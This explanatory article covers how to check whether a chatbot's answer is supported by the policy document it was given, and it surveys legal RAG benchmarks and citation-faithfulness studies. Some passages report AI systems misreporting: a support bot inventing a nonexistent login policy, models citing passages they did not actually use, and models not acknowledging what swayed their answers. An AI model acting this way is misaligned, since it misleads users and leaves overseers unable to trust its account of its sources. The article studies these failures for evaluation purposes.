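# Checking that a model's answer is supported by the policy document it was given

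## What it means for an answer to be grounded in a document

Many organisations use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions about their own rules. An employer might give the model its staff handbook, or an airline its refund terms. An answer is grounded when the document given to the model, called the source document, supports what the answer states. Checking whether an answer is grounded means comparing it with the source document, which is different from checking whether it is true.

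The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims decision, describes a chatbot answer that contradicted the airline's policy. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The website's chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to Air Canada's bereavement travel page, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the reduction six days after the first booking, and did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

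The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars ($650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees). Air Canada had also relied on terms in its tariff, but it did not file the relevant part, and the tribunal would not accept a description in its place.

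*Moffatt* illustrates an unsupported answer, but it is not evidence about language models, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company spokesperson said that the chatbot's development predated generative AI, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the ruling, mentions the possibility that the chatbot was scripted and that its script was wrong or outdated. Commentators nevertheless often treat the case as an example of a language model inventing things, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press article, still discusses it under the heading of AI chatbot hallucinations.

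The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, itself blamed an AI system for a false answer sent to customers. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that customers who complained of sudden logouts received an email from "Sam", an AI support bot, attributing the logouts to a new login policy that did not exist. The check that would have caught the Air Canada error would also have caught this one, since it requires only the answer and the company's actual rules, not knowledge of what kind of software wrote the answer.

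### How a model gets the document

The simplest method is to paste the whole policy into the prompt, the input the model reads before it answers. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), such prompts averaged about 11,600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for an airline's baggage rules and fewer than 500 for a short set of workplace conduct rules.

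The other method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software cuts the organisation's documents into passages, usually called chunks, and builds a searchable index of them. It then finds the chunks that best match each question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from those. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes RAG as still the dominant way of grounding models in outside text, although pasting in the full text generally gives more accurate answers at a much higher cost. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) points to contradictory findings in recent work comparing the two methods, and to evidence that models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long input than of material near either end. Some developers try both. In the project described in *Derivation Prompting* (2026), one version added the most relevant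 chunks to the prompt, and another inserted every document in full, without a search.

In RAG, the model sees only what the search returns, which may not include the passage with the answer. *StrucChunk* (2026) gives an example from India's Code of Criminal Procedure, in which a user asks about the conditions for detention under Section 167(2)(a). The software had split the text every 512 tokens, and one split fell inside Section 167. The chunk with the answer therefore began "(a) where he is accused" and had no section number, and it did not appear among the top five results. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) found the same problem with the German Civil Code, where fixed-size chunks routinely separated a rule's conditions from its consequences. Chunks that followed the code's sections and subsections did better.

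### An example policy

Suppose an employer's bereavement leave policy contains these sections:

- Section 1. Paid leave under this policy requires at least 12 months' service.
- Section 2. An employee may take up to 5 days' paid leave on the death of a member of the employee's immediate family.
- Section 3. "Immediate family" means a spouse or partner, parent, child or sibling.
- Section 4. The employee must request leave within 14 days of the death.
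- Section 7. An employee may take 1 day's paid leave on the death of a grandparent.

An employee with two years' service writes, "My grandmother died on Monday. What leave am I due?" The answer is one day's paid leave, which the employee must request within 14 days of the death. Two years' service meets the requirement in section 1. Section 3 does not list grandmothers, so the employee gets the one day in section 7 rather than the five days in section 2.

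If the whole policy is in the prompt, the model has everything it needs. With RAG, a search might return the adjacent sections 1 to 4 but miss section 7. The model would then have no indication that employees get any leave when a grandparent dies, and it could tell the employee there is none without contradicting the text it was given.

### Claims and verdicts

Now suppose the model has the full policy and replies: "I'm sorry for your loss. You have enough service to qualify for paid leave. A grandmother counts as immediate family, so you can take up to 5 days. You will need to provide a death certificate."

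A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. This reply contains four claims and a condolence, which needs no support from a policy. Each claim is supported if the source document establishes it, contradicted if the document rules it out, and not addressed if the document does neither. Section 1 and the two years mentioned in the question support the claim about service. Section 3 contradicts the claim that a grandmother counts as immediate family, and section 7 contradicts the claim about 5 days. The claim about the death certificate is not addressed, because the policy neither requires one nor rules out requiring one.

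An answer is grounded only if the source document supports every claim in it that needs support. The unsupported claim about the death certificate would be enough to make the reply about the grandmother ungrounded, even if the employer's payroll office does ask for a certificate in practice.

The three verdicts come from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. In *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) applied the task to 607 non-disclosure agreements. They wrote 17 statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination", and annotators marked each one as entailed by a given contract, contradicting it or not mentioned in it. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Where a contract entailed or contradicted the statement, the annotators also marked the sentences that justified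 the verdict. No particular sentence can justify a "not mentioned" verdict, so a checker can be confident in it only after reading the whole document.

A single word can change whether a policy supports an answer. Section 3 of the leave policy uses "means", which introduces a complete list, so it rules out a grandmother. If it used "includes" instead, the list would be open, and section 3 alone would not settle whether a grandmother is covered.

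### The "according to" test

How strongly a document must support a claim to establish it is still a matter of judgement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) tries to make this precise with a definition called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to the source passages *P* that the system supplies with it if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". For example, a hearer who had read Air Canada's page would not affirm that, according to the page, a passenger may apply for the bereavement fare after travelling.

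Before applying the test, the checker must work out what the statement means in context. Rashkin and colleagues use a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, in which the user asks how old he was when it came out and the system replies "he was 25 years old". On its own, that reply could be about anyone at any time. The checker therefore replaces it with a sentence that means the same thing but can be understood without the conversation, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Linguists call this sentence an explicature. If the reply is too unclear to rewrite this way, the checker fails it without looking at the source. In the leave example, the checker expands a reply of "one day" to "an employee with two years' service whose grandmother died on Monday is due one day's paid leave" and compares that sentence with the policy.

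The source does not have to state the answer explicitly. The passage on Harrison gives his date of birth and the month of the album's release, from which the reader can calculate his age at the time. Readers also use background knowledge. No section of the leave policy defines a grandmother as a grandparent, but any reader will know that she is one. One example from Rashkin and colleagues requires both arithmetic and background knowledge. It adds up the running times of three films to get the length of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy, so the reader has to know that those films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that the generic hearer is an idealisation, and the real annotators who tried out the test could differ in what they knew and how strictly they applied it.

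Under this test, annotators were instructed to mark an answer "not fully attributable" if the source backs only some of its information, or if the answer leaves out important context or changes a small detail. For example, "Any employee can take a day's leave when a grandparent dies" fails because it omits the 12 months' service required by section 1, even though it looks like a fair paraphrase of section 7. The test is pass or fail, so it does not distinguish claims the source contradicts from claims the source does not address. It also does not assess factual correctness, since Rashkin and colleagues treat the reliability of the source as a separate matter.

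### Why policies are hard to check against

*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) contrasts UK government pages on public policy, where the parts depend on one another and an answer often holds only under conditions, with encyclopedia articles, where most sentences can stand alone. In one of its examples, Ann has lost her husband and asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. As his wife, she meets the rule on relationship to the deceased. But she must also be arranging a funeral in the UK, and she might not get the payment if another close relative of his is in work. Ann has mentioned neither point, so the page supports a "yes" under one condition and a "no" under another, but not an unqualified "yes".

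Exceptions cause trouble because they can be far from the rule they change, as section 7 of the leave policy is from section 2. Of the contracts that Koreeda and Manning analysed for this, 44 percent had at least one case where an exception in a separate passage, sometimes pages away, reversed a general rule. In 81 percent, the evidence for at least one verdict was in separate places. Exceptions are also hard for models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given a policy and a conversation could identify the exact set of rules that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, did so in 54.0 percent of cases when each rule stood alone, but in only 35.3 percent when the policies also contained exceptions and conditional rules.

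The search step in RAG has a similar weakness. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) reports a test of 231 questions in which a system's top five results contained, on average, about 36 percent of the relevant law. The average fell to 23 percent for the 41 questions that depended on an exception clause, and to 12 percent for those that needed a chain of several articles, though there were only five of these.

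Defined terms can override ordinary usage. Section 3 of the leave policy defines "immediate family" more narrowly than plenty of people would, since they would include a grandmother. The *Moffatt* decision records no dispute that a grandmother counts. Koreeda and Manning describe contracts that allow a company to share information with its "Representatives", which a definition elsewhere in the contract may extend to outside professional advisers. Somewhat to their surprise, their model did no worse on contracts with such definitions, so the difficulty may be greater for a reader who has only an extract.

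A grounded answer must also preserve the force of a rule. Policies consist largely of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, use the term deontic reasoning for working out what follows from them. Section 2 supports "you may take up to 5 days" but not "you must take 5 days". "May" can also signal that someone else decides. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, discuss a UK page on workplace grievances, under which a worker "may also be able to" bring a family member to the meeting, depending on the employer's own procedure. The page supports neither "you can bring your sister" nor "you cannot". Xiao and Cai call a decision underdetermined when the policy and the facts of the case leave its outcome open, and they stress that a lack of support for one answer does not establish the opposite answer.

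Some criteria also require judgement. Nair and colleagues place policies on a range from those with objective criteria, such as the weight of a bag, to those with subjective ones, such as whether a message is meant to cause harm. The leave policy is near the objective end, but the word "partner" in it could still need interpreting.

Thresholds and dates are often easy to check, but the usual mistake is to attach the right number to the wrong event. Section 4 gives the employee 14 days from the death, so an answer that allows 14 days from the funeral contradicts it. Section 1 requires 12 months' service but does not specify whether to count it on the day of the death, of the request or of the leave itself. This matters only for employees close to the threshold, such as someone who reaches 12 months in the week of the funeral, because the day used can affect whether their leave is paid.

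## How being grounded differs from being correct

Suppose the employer has replaced the leave policy with a newer version, which came into force before the grandmother died. It differs only in section 7, which now gives 3 days' paid leave on the death of a grandparent instead of 1. Nobody has updated the chatbot, so its source document is still the old version. Whether an answer is grounded depends on the old version, but whether it is true depends on the new one:

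| Answer | Grounded in the old version? | True under the new version? |
|---|---|---|
| "You must request leave within 14 days of the death." | Yes (section 4) | Yes (section 4 is unchanged) |
| "You can take 1 day's paid leave." | Yes (section 7) | No |
| "You can take 3 days' paid leave." | No | Yes |
| "You can take 5 days' paid leave." | No | No |

The chatbot could give the 3-day answer if the employer publishes its policies online and the model's training data included the new policy. Researchers call the information a model retains from training its parametric memory. The answer would be right, but it would fail a check against the source document. The 1-day answer would pass the same check, and the employee would lose two days' paid leave.

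If the employer then gives the chatbot the new version, the 3-day answer becomes grounded and the 1-day answer is no longer grounded, although the employee's entitlement has not changed.

### Why policies are a special case

A policy in force creates the entitlements it describes, whereas most reference works describe facts that do not depend on them, such as the height of a mountain. Employees get 3 days for a grandparent because section 7 gives them 3 days. An answer about an entitlement under the policy is therefore usually true if it is grounded in the version in force. It can still be false if the question contains a mistake, for example if the employee with "two years' service" has worked there for only ten months.

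Policies also contain statements about the outside world, and putting these in a policy does not make them true. Suppose the leave policy added that the law gives employees no right to leave when a child dies. In a country where the law does give that right, an answer repeating the sentence would be grounded but false. A policy can also be wrong about smaller facts, such as the payroll office's phone number. The law can affect the entitlements themselves too, since an employer generally cannot take away leave that a statute grants. To check whether grounded answers are also true, someone can therefore concentrate on whether the policy is current and on what it says about things the employer does not control.

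A model that follows its source closely will repeat the source's errors. In an experiment described in *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967 in the passages they gave a model. The model replied that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967, and cited the passages. Another model, asked when the last season of the TV show *Jersey Shore* aired, gave the planted year of 2029 but added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and might be an error.

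A policy chatbot that behaved like the second model might reply that its copy of the policy gives 1 day, but that a newer version may give 3. This would probably help the employee more than either number alone. But a strict check would mark the warning about a newer version as not addressed, because the old policy doesn't mention one.

### When each property matters more

The employee cares whether the answer is true. The people running the chatbot also need to know whether it is grounded, because that affects what they should fix. If an answer is grounded but false, they need to correct or replace the document. If it is ungrounded, the fault lies in the model, its instructions or the search that supplies its passages, and a new document may not help.

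Groundedness matters more when the question is about the document itself. A manager handling a complaint about leave taken last year needs to know what the old version allowed, so the 3-day answer would not help. Groundedness is also easier to check in one respect, because checking factual correctness requires a reliable account of the facts besides the source document.

### Errors in legal research tools

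*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known attempts to measure both groundedness and correctness. It tested three commercial tools that use RAG to answer lawyers' questions: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. It also tested GPT-4 without any documents.

They called a response correct if it was factually accurate and relevant, even if it answered only part of the question, and incorrect if it contained any false information. They then sorted the correct responses by their citations:

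- A grounded response supports its key statements with valid references to relevant legal documents.
- A misgrounded response cites sources for its key statements, but misinterprets them or cites ones that do not apply.
- An ungrounded response gives no citations for its key statements.

One example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" is correct, and it is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. The same answer is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

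Magesh and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. They classed ungrounded responses and refusals as incomplete, reasoning that an answer without a citation makes no false assertion about a source. By these rules, an answer of "3 days" would be incomplete if it had no citation and a hallucination if it cited the old section 7.

The 1-day answer would also count as a hallucination because it is incorrect, and the graders would never check whether it was grounded. The hallucination rate therefore counts both answers that faithfully repeat a bad source and answers that no source supports. In one error of the first kind, Lexis+ AI applied a legal test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real case that described the test and was itself still good law.

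The researchers registered their 202 queries in advance so that they could not pick them based on how the tools performed. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded the responses by hand, and another grader regraded a sample. All three tools did better than GPT-4, but Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one query in six, and Westlaw's tool did so on a third of them.

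The low rate for Ask Practical Law AI is less impressive given that 62 percent of its responses were incomplete. Lexis+ AI gave correct and grounded responses to 65 percent of the queries. Westlaw's responses were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. One false statement was enough to fail a response, so longer responses had more chances to fail.

### What lawyers mean by "grounded"

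Magesh and colleagues say they use "grounded" differently from computer scientists, who ask only whether an answer agrees with the documents given to the model. In the legal sense, the cited authority must also govern the question. If the search returns a case from the wrong state and the model summarises it accurately, a computer scientist can call the answer grounded, but a lawyer would call it misgrounded. The 1-day answer is also grounded only in the computer scientists' sense, because it rests on a superseded policy.

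The legal sense suits a product that chooses its own sources, because a lawyer who relies on the wrong case does not much care whether the search or the model was at fault. An organisation trying to fix its chatbot needs to know which one failed, so it helps to use "grounded" only for agreement with the source document, and to ask separately whether that document is the one that applies.

In the position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue that a legal claim needs an authority that exists, supports the claim, applies to the case, is current and has the status the answer gives it. Their main example is a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals, but its next paragraph gives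 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Answering "yes" is therefore wrong, even with an accurate citation to the 30-day limit.

That answer could pass a check against the source document if the search gave the model only the 30-day paragraph. But if the model received the whole rule, the 60-day paragraph contradicts the answer.

A citation may link to a real document that doesn't support the claim attached to it. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues found this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) discusses *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over briefs prepared with Westlaw's newer tool, CoCounsel. The briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations.

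Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, also distinguish citing a real case for something it does not say from inventing one. They asked eight successive ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and counted as errors only citations that matched no real case or paired one case's name with another's reference. The error rate fell from around 25 percent for early models to 1.2 percent for a version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6 percent for GPT-5.1. They describe these figures as a lower bound because the count leaves out real cases cited for claims they do not support.

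### Later tests of legal tools

As LLRX points out, the error rates in *Hallucination-Free?* describe products from the spring of 2024 and shouldn't be taken as the rates of current ones, because both vendors have since released new tools. LLRX also reports that both vendors disputed the findings and that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower error rate.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two vendors' newer features for surveying the law of all 50 US states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw's tool was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50 percent. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it.

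This test measured whether the answers were correct, not whether the cited statutes supported them. Its answer key came from a compilation by government lawyers. When Afane and colleagues checked the apparent errors of a third tool, STARA, which some of them had helped develop, they found that the lawyers had missed relevant laws. Correcting for this raised STARA's score from 83 to 92 percent. The researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so those tools' true scores may differ from the published ones.

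Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gave 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist tools and a group of lawyers. The four AI products scored within four points of one another and outscored the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The market leaders did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The results therefore do not show whether the tools from the 2024 test have improved.

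*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* by Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) is the closest thing to a recent test of support. They built eight systems by combining two search methods with four models, and asked each system 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. They split each answer into claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or failed to support any of them. The best system, which used GPT-5, had at least one such claim in 20 percent of its answers on data protection and 8 percent on the civil code. The worst rates were close to 50 percent.

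Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. For the best system on the civil code, this was 17 percent of answers, about twice the rate for contradicted and unsupported claims combined. That is impossible if both rates are based on the same comparison, so the figures don't reliably show how many of the faulty claims were contradicted and how many merely lacked support.

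### Whether the model used the passage it cites

Even a citation that supports its claim can mislead about where the answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) discuss a model that says Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage saying so. The output is the same whether the model got the answer from the passage or already knew it and then looked for a passage that matched, which they call post-rationalisation.

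They call a citation faithful if the cited document is among those supplied to the model, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Tests of support cover only the second of these conditions. To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues ran an experiment on Command R+, a model trained to give answers with citations:

1. They asked the model questions from a public dataset, gave it five retrieved passages for each and recorded which passages it cited.
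2. They took a short statement from the answer, usually a few words such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. They asked the question again and recorded whether the model now cited the altered passage for that statement.

A model that cites what it has used should ignore a few stray words. The model repeated the original statement 63 to 70 percent of the time. In those cases, it cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when the passage came from an unrelated document, 55 percent when the first answer had cited the passage for something else, and 57 percent when the passage was relevant but the first answer had not cited it.

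The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. This figure is the rate at which one model cited planted text in the condition where it did so most often. It does not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful.

A later version of the experiment, reported in Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), gave much lower figures. It used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each result with a control in which nothing was planted. When the researchers planted words in relevant passages that the model had not cited, the model followed them for 9 to 15 percent of cited sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the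 researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. None was detectably more faithful in its citations, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one.

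Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of the experiment. The altered passage really does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. They did not examine individual cases to see how often this explains the result.

Abbas and colleagues avoid this problem by altering the passages. They pick a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the false number, and relied on memory if it repeats the original. Across six models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the answers they could classify came from memory, and the larger models nearly always attached citations to these answers too.

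The measured rates depend on details of the method. An early version left the original year in the passage titles given to the models, which roughly doubled the rates. The size of the date change also affected them. For one model, 4.6 percent of answers came from memory when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3 percent when it was more than a century away. Rejecting a date that is a century off may be good judgement, so the smaller changes are a better test of whether a model uses its sources.

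Abbas and colleagues conclude that support checks cannot detect answers from memory, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This is right for ordinary use, where memory and document usually agree, but their test does not really demonstrate it. The cited passages in the test contradicted the answers from memory, so a competent support check should have rejected those answers. The automatic checkers did not reject them, which is evidence that those checkers were weak.

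Research on models' internals also suggests that citations can be superficial. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced which components of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, determine whether it adds a citation. They found that the decision relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the passage and the answer mention the same person or thing.

Asking the model what it relied on does not solve the problem. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to state what their answers depended on. To test whether the suggestion had influenced a model, they asked the same question four times without it. Nine of the models acknowledged the suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71 percent of those cases,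 but also credited it in 65 percent of the cases where it had made no difference. Training helped a good deal, raising one small model's accuracy from 49 percent, no better than guessing, to 86 percent.

### Does it matter how the model reached its answer?

For an employee relying on a single answer about a policy, it doesn't seem to matter whether the model read the answer in the document or remembered it. If the chatbot says 3 days and cites the section of the current policy that gives 3 days, the employee is entitled to 3 days either way, because the entitlement comes from the policy.

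Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. But agreement between two independent sources is usually better evidence than one source repeated. Zhou and colleagues apply this reasoning to a user's suggestion, counting the model's agreement as independent support if it would have given the same answer anyway. In any case, the employee can read the policy and does not need the model's agreement as evidence.

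A reader who checks only the cited passage could miss an error. A model that has already settled on 5 days may cite section 2, which does give 5 days for immediate family, without considering section 7. The same error can occur when the citation is faithful, because a model can base its answer on section 2 and overlook section 7. The remedy is to check the answer against the whole policy.

Citation faithfulness matters most when an organisation tests a sample of answers and then trusts the rest. Suppose a model has learned from other employers' handbooks that one day of bereavement leave is usual for a grandparent. While the policy also gives one day, the model's answers will be correct and well supported, and it will pass the test. When section 7 changes to three days, the model may still say one day, even when given the new version. Checking each new answer against the policy would catch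 this error, but the earlier test would not have revealed the risk.

The employer can check for this problem in advance with the method that Abbas and colleagues used. The employer would change "1 day" to "2 days" everywhere in a test copy of the policy and ask the question again. If the model still answers "1 day", it is not relying on the document. The new figure should be plausible, so that there is no good reason to reject it.

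### Tests of knowledge without a document

Some well-known tests, such as Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience, measure what models know without giving them anything to read. The GPT-4 part of the study by Magesh and colleagues did the same. These tests compare answers with the facts, unlike FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that supplies a document with each question. A good score on a knowledge test shows that a model's memory is reliable on the subjects covered, which will rarely include one employer's leave policy.

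Greater knowledge may even make a model less likely to follow its source document. Among the five sizes of Qwen2.5 that Abbas and colleagues tested, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2 percent in the smallest to 13.3 percent in the largest. They also split the questions by whether one mid-sized model could answer them correctly without any passages. When the passages contained the false date, that model answered from memory on 13.2 percent of the questions it already knew and 2.9 percent of the others. The largest Qwen2.5 model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in larger models.

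## Settling which policy applies and whether it answers the question

Before judging any claim, the checker has to identify the policy that applies to the case asked about, in the version in force, because even a careful comparison with the wrong policy is worthless. The checker also has to find out whether that policy answers the question, since sometimes the right reply is that it does not.

### Identifying the governing document

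A policy governs a case if it meets four conditions:

- It is the approved text, not a draft or an old copy.
- It was in force on the date that matters for the case.
- It covers the person the question is about.
- It takes precedence over any other policy that applies to the same case and gives a different answer.

It can be unclear which date determines the version of a policy that applies. Suppose an employee's grandmother dies on 30 March, a new version of the leave policy takes effect on 1 April, and the employee requests leave on 2 April. The checker needs to know whether the entitlement depends on the date of the death or the date of the request. A well-drafted new version will specify this. If the new version doesn't, the people responsible for the policy have to decide.

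Search software often misses the governing document because it ranks documents by how closely they resemble the question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a software security flaw has been fixed. The notice that disclosed the flaw closely resembles the question, but the release note for the fix, which came out two months later, uses different vocabulary. The release note therefore ranked 420th out of 2,300 documents, and the system answered that the flaw was still open.

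Documents that are too similar are also a problem. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a system for official rules, where successive versions of a measure, or parallel measures from different cities, can have nearly identical wording but never apply to the same case. The system records each document's dates, earlier and later versions, and scope by place, time and regulated subject. It removes documents that do not fit the question and answers only if the remaining ones meet the question's scope and version requirements.

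Always choosing the newest document can also lead to the wrong source. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a test that covers 60 invented policy topics, such as parental leave, each with four successive versions. Some questions are about the value on a past date, so an older version is the right source. For some topics, the collection also contains a recent Slack message with a wrong figure, which should not override the official policy.

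### Citing a real passage from the wrong policy

Suppose the employer has a separate policy for agency workers, which gives them 2 days' unpaid leave on the death of a grandparent. The employee with two years' service asks about her grandmother, and the chatbot replies, "You can take 2 days' unpaid leave", citing that policy. The cited passage supports the reply, so comparing the two reveals no error. But the policy does not cover this employee, so lawyers would call the answer misgrounded, in the sense described earlier.

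An answer can also use only some of the rules that apply. If the leave policy sets the number of days and a payroll policy sets the rate of pay, an answer about how much the employee will receive needs both.

Two metrics measure these errors, given a list of the documents that govern each test question. Document precision is the share of cited documents that are on the list. Document recall is the share of listed documents that the answer cites. Suppose documents A and B govern a question and the answer cites A, C and D. Precision is 1/3 because only one of the three cited documents governs the question. Recall is 1/2 because the answer cites one of the two governing documents. If the answer had cited only A, precision would have been 1 and recall would still have been 1/2.

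*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) used these measures to test how AI agents, which are models that can search and run tools by themselves, audited hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. There were 25 such questions, each asked about 30 patients, making 750 cases. The agents could search the patient's records and a collection of clinical policies. The collection was the same for every case, so the agents had to work out which policies applied. Experts had listed one to four governing documents for each question.

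The agents cited policies by document and line numbers. Software checked whether each citation resolved, meaning that the document was in the collection and the line numbers were valid. A language model then judged whether the cited lines supported the specific claim attached to them, as opposed to merely discussing the same topic. The published results, from August 2026, cover 16 systems:

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
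|---|---|---|
| Citations that resolve | 95.4% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 100% (five systems) |
| Resolved citations that support their claim | 46.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash) | 81.4% (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Document precision | 76.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 89.9% (Qwen 3.7 Plus) |
| Document recall | 40.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 70.3% (Claude Opus 5) |

Nearly all the citations led to real passages, but in a typical system about 40 percent of those passages did not support the claim. A check that only confirmed the passage existed would have missed all of these errors. The true share may be somewhat below 40 percent, because the judging models sometimes rejected citations where the claim matched the passage almost word for word.

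The systems mostly cited documents that governed the case, but they missed many others that also applied. Low recall seems the more serious fault for a policy chatbot, because a missing document may contain the exception that changes the answer, while an extra one may be harmless background. Precision can also make a system that seldom cites anything look better than it is, because Chatrath and colleagues excluded reports with no policy citations from the precision figures but counted them as zero for recall.

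Low recall does not prove that an agent lacked a rule, since it may have read a document without citing it or learned a published standard in training. In a smaller test of five systems on 148 cases, removing the policy collection changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +2.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Some questions also stated the criteria to apply. A chatbot could not rely on its training for an employer's unpublished leave policy.

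### When two policies conflict

Organisations revise their policies at different times, and the revised versions do not always agree. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines two clauses as contradictory if both apply to some situation and no single course of action can satisfy both. Under this definition, two clauses conflict if they give different officials the final say over the same request, but different leave rules for faculty and temporary staff do not, because nobody is subject to both.

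This definition is slightly too narrow for checking answers. Suppose a managers' guide gives employees 28 days to request bereavement leave, but section 4 of the leave policy gives them 14. An employee who asks on day 10 satisfies both, so by this definition the two do not contradict each other. But an employee who asks on day 20 is late under the policy and on time under the guide. In practice, As Sami and colleagues do count differing deadlines as contradictions. For a checker, the useful test is whether the two clauses give different answers to the question asked.

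Comparing every clause with every other is slow. One of the collections in the study, a local government's personnel policies, has 1,755 clauses and therefore about 1.5 million pairs. CLASH narrows these down in two stages:

1. A model adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and whom it applies to, and also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict it. Software uses both to find the 25 likeliest conflicts for each clause, which left about 31,000 pairs in this collection. A small model then discards the pairs with no plausible conflict.
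2. A larger model rereads each remaining pair along with the five clauses before and after each one. Many apparent conflicts turn out to be a general rule and its exception, which is often in the next clause.

Real policies don't come with a list of their contradictions, so the researchers wrote 100 conflicting clauses and planted them in the local government's policies. The first stage selected 490 candidate pairs, which included 92 of the 100 contradictions. In the second stage, GPT-5.1 confirmed 76 of those 92 and raised 5 false alarms. Without the surrounding clauses, it confirmed 81 but raised 29 false alarms. On the University of South Florida's personnel rules, the full method found 43 of 50 planted contradictions and raised 6 false alarms.

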